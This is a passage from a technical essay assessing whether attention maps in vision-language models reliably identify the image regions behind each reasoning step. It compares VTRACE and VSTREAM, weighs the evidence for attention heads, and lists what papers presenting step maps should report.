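The researchers tested the rankings by removing or restoring tokens in order of importance and measuring the probability of the original response. A good ranking gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score. On the image patches of MMStar, a general visual benchmark, VTRACE scored 0.352 for deletion and 0.600 for insertion, compared with 0.384 and 0.563 for the best of seven other methods. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE improved the average deletion score by 18.0% and the average insertion score by 7.1% over six benchmarks.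 Neither paper tests the other's method, and they use different measures, so these figures do not show which method is better.

VSTREAM comes closer to testing specificity because it scores regions separately for each step. But the correlation compares regions only within a step, so if the same few regions mattered throughout a chain, a single map copied to every step could achieve a high correlation. To test specificity, the researchers could compare each step's predicted scores with the measured effects for every step in the chain and check whether the scores best match the effects for their own step.

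They found that the scores moved about twice as far during reasoning in chains that led to a wrong answer as in successful chains. Longer chains may account for part of this, but the result is a reason not to treat movement as a sign of good reasoning. A model whose attention shifts aimlessly between regions may still produce maps that are easy to tell apart.

VTRACE can take a single sentence as its target, but its main test covered whole responses. Adding up direct and indirect paths may make the maps of different steps more alike. Suppose the cyclist contributes 0.8 to the first sentence, the traffic light contributes 0.4 to the second, and the first sentence contributes 0.5 to the second. With $\gamma=1$, the cyclist indirectly contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the second sentence. The direct map for that sentence would highlight only the traffic light, while the map over all paths would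 highlight both equally.

The second map might describe the sentence's grounding more completely, but it would be harder to identify. VTRACE subtracts a component shared by the image tokens, not one shared by the maps of different steps.

### The case for attention maps

Defenders of attention can cite VSTREAM, a weighted sum of attention weights that predicts the effects of blocking image regions about as well as methods that need far more computation. The attention weights contained this information, but averaging over every head had obscured it. Wang and colleagues likewise found that switching off the four heads that best locate evidence lowered accuracy much more than switching off random heads.

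A model's own attention can also improve its answers. Liu and colleagues turned the attention of selected deep layers into a mask, used it to highlight parts of the image, and asked the model the question again. Accuracy rose in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the effect of the path through the image and suppressed the direct path. On a larger set of trials, this raised the robot arm's rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6%.

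Attention maps are also useful for finding mistakes, even when the identification score is low, because this use does not require a different map for every sentence. If none of the heads that normally locate objects attends to the traffic light at any point, a developer has good reason to check whether the model detected it.

The defence is convincing for selected heads and for maps that researchers have checked with interventions. It gives much less support to maps averaged over all heads, and it does not yet show that each step's map belongs to that step. VSTREAM's results make it plausible that some combination of heads would pass the identification test, but this still needs to be tested.

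### What to report beside a step map

A paper that presents step maps as evidence for individual sentences should report at least the following:

- The heads, layers and tokens behind the maps, the normalisation, the treatment of sinks, and how the researchers chose all of these.
- Identification accuracy over a stated set of chains, with its confidence interval, chance accuracy, the position-only baseline and the region oracle. The paper should also state which steps it left out.
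- The chain's mean map, printed on the same colour scale as the step maps, so that readers can see the shared component for themselves.
- The effect on each sentence of covering its own region, compared with covering other steps' regions and regions of the same size elsewhere.

The last item should include the effects themselves as well as the differences between them. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy point out that the cite gap cannot exceed the share of answers that change when the cited boxes disappear. Across their models, this share was only 2.3% on NExT-QA, so no control could have produced a large gap.

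The numbers fit in two sentences, as in this invented example: "A fixed overlap rule assigned 52% of maps to the right step (95% interval 48–56%), compared with 31% by chance, 35% from position alone and 84% for the region oracle. Covering a step's own region lowered its log-probability by 1.4, compared with 0.3 for the other steps' regions and 0.2 for random regions." A reader could conclude that the maps carry some information about their steps, though far less than perfect maps would, and that the sentences depend on the regions they mention.

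These checks take a modest amount of compute on an open model. For a chain with four observations, the comparison between steps takes five passes over the saved text, one with the original image and one for each covered region. The random regions add a few more. A paper without these results can still include the heatmaps, but its captions should describe them as pictures of the model's attention, not as evidence for the sentences beside them.
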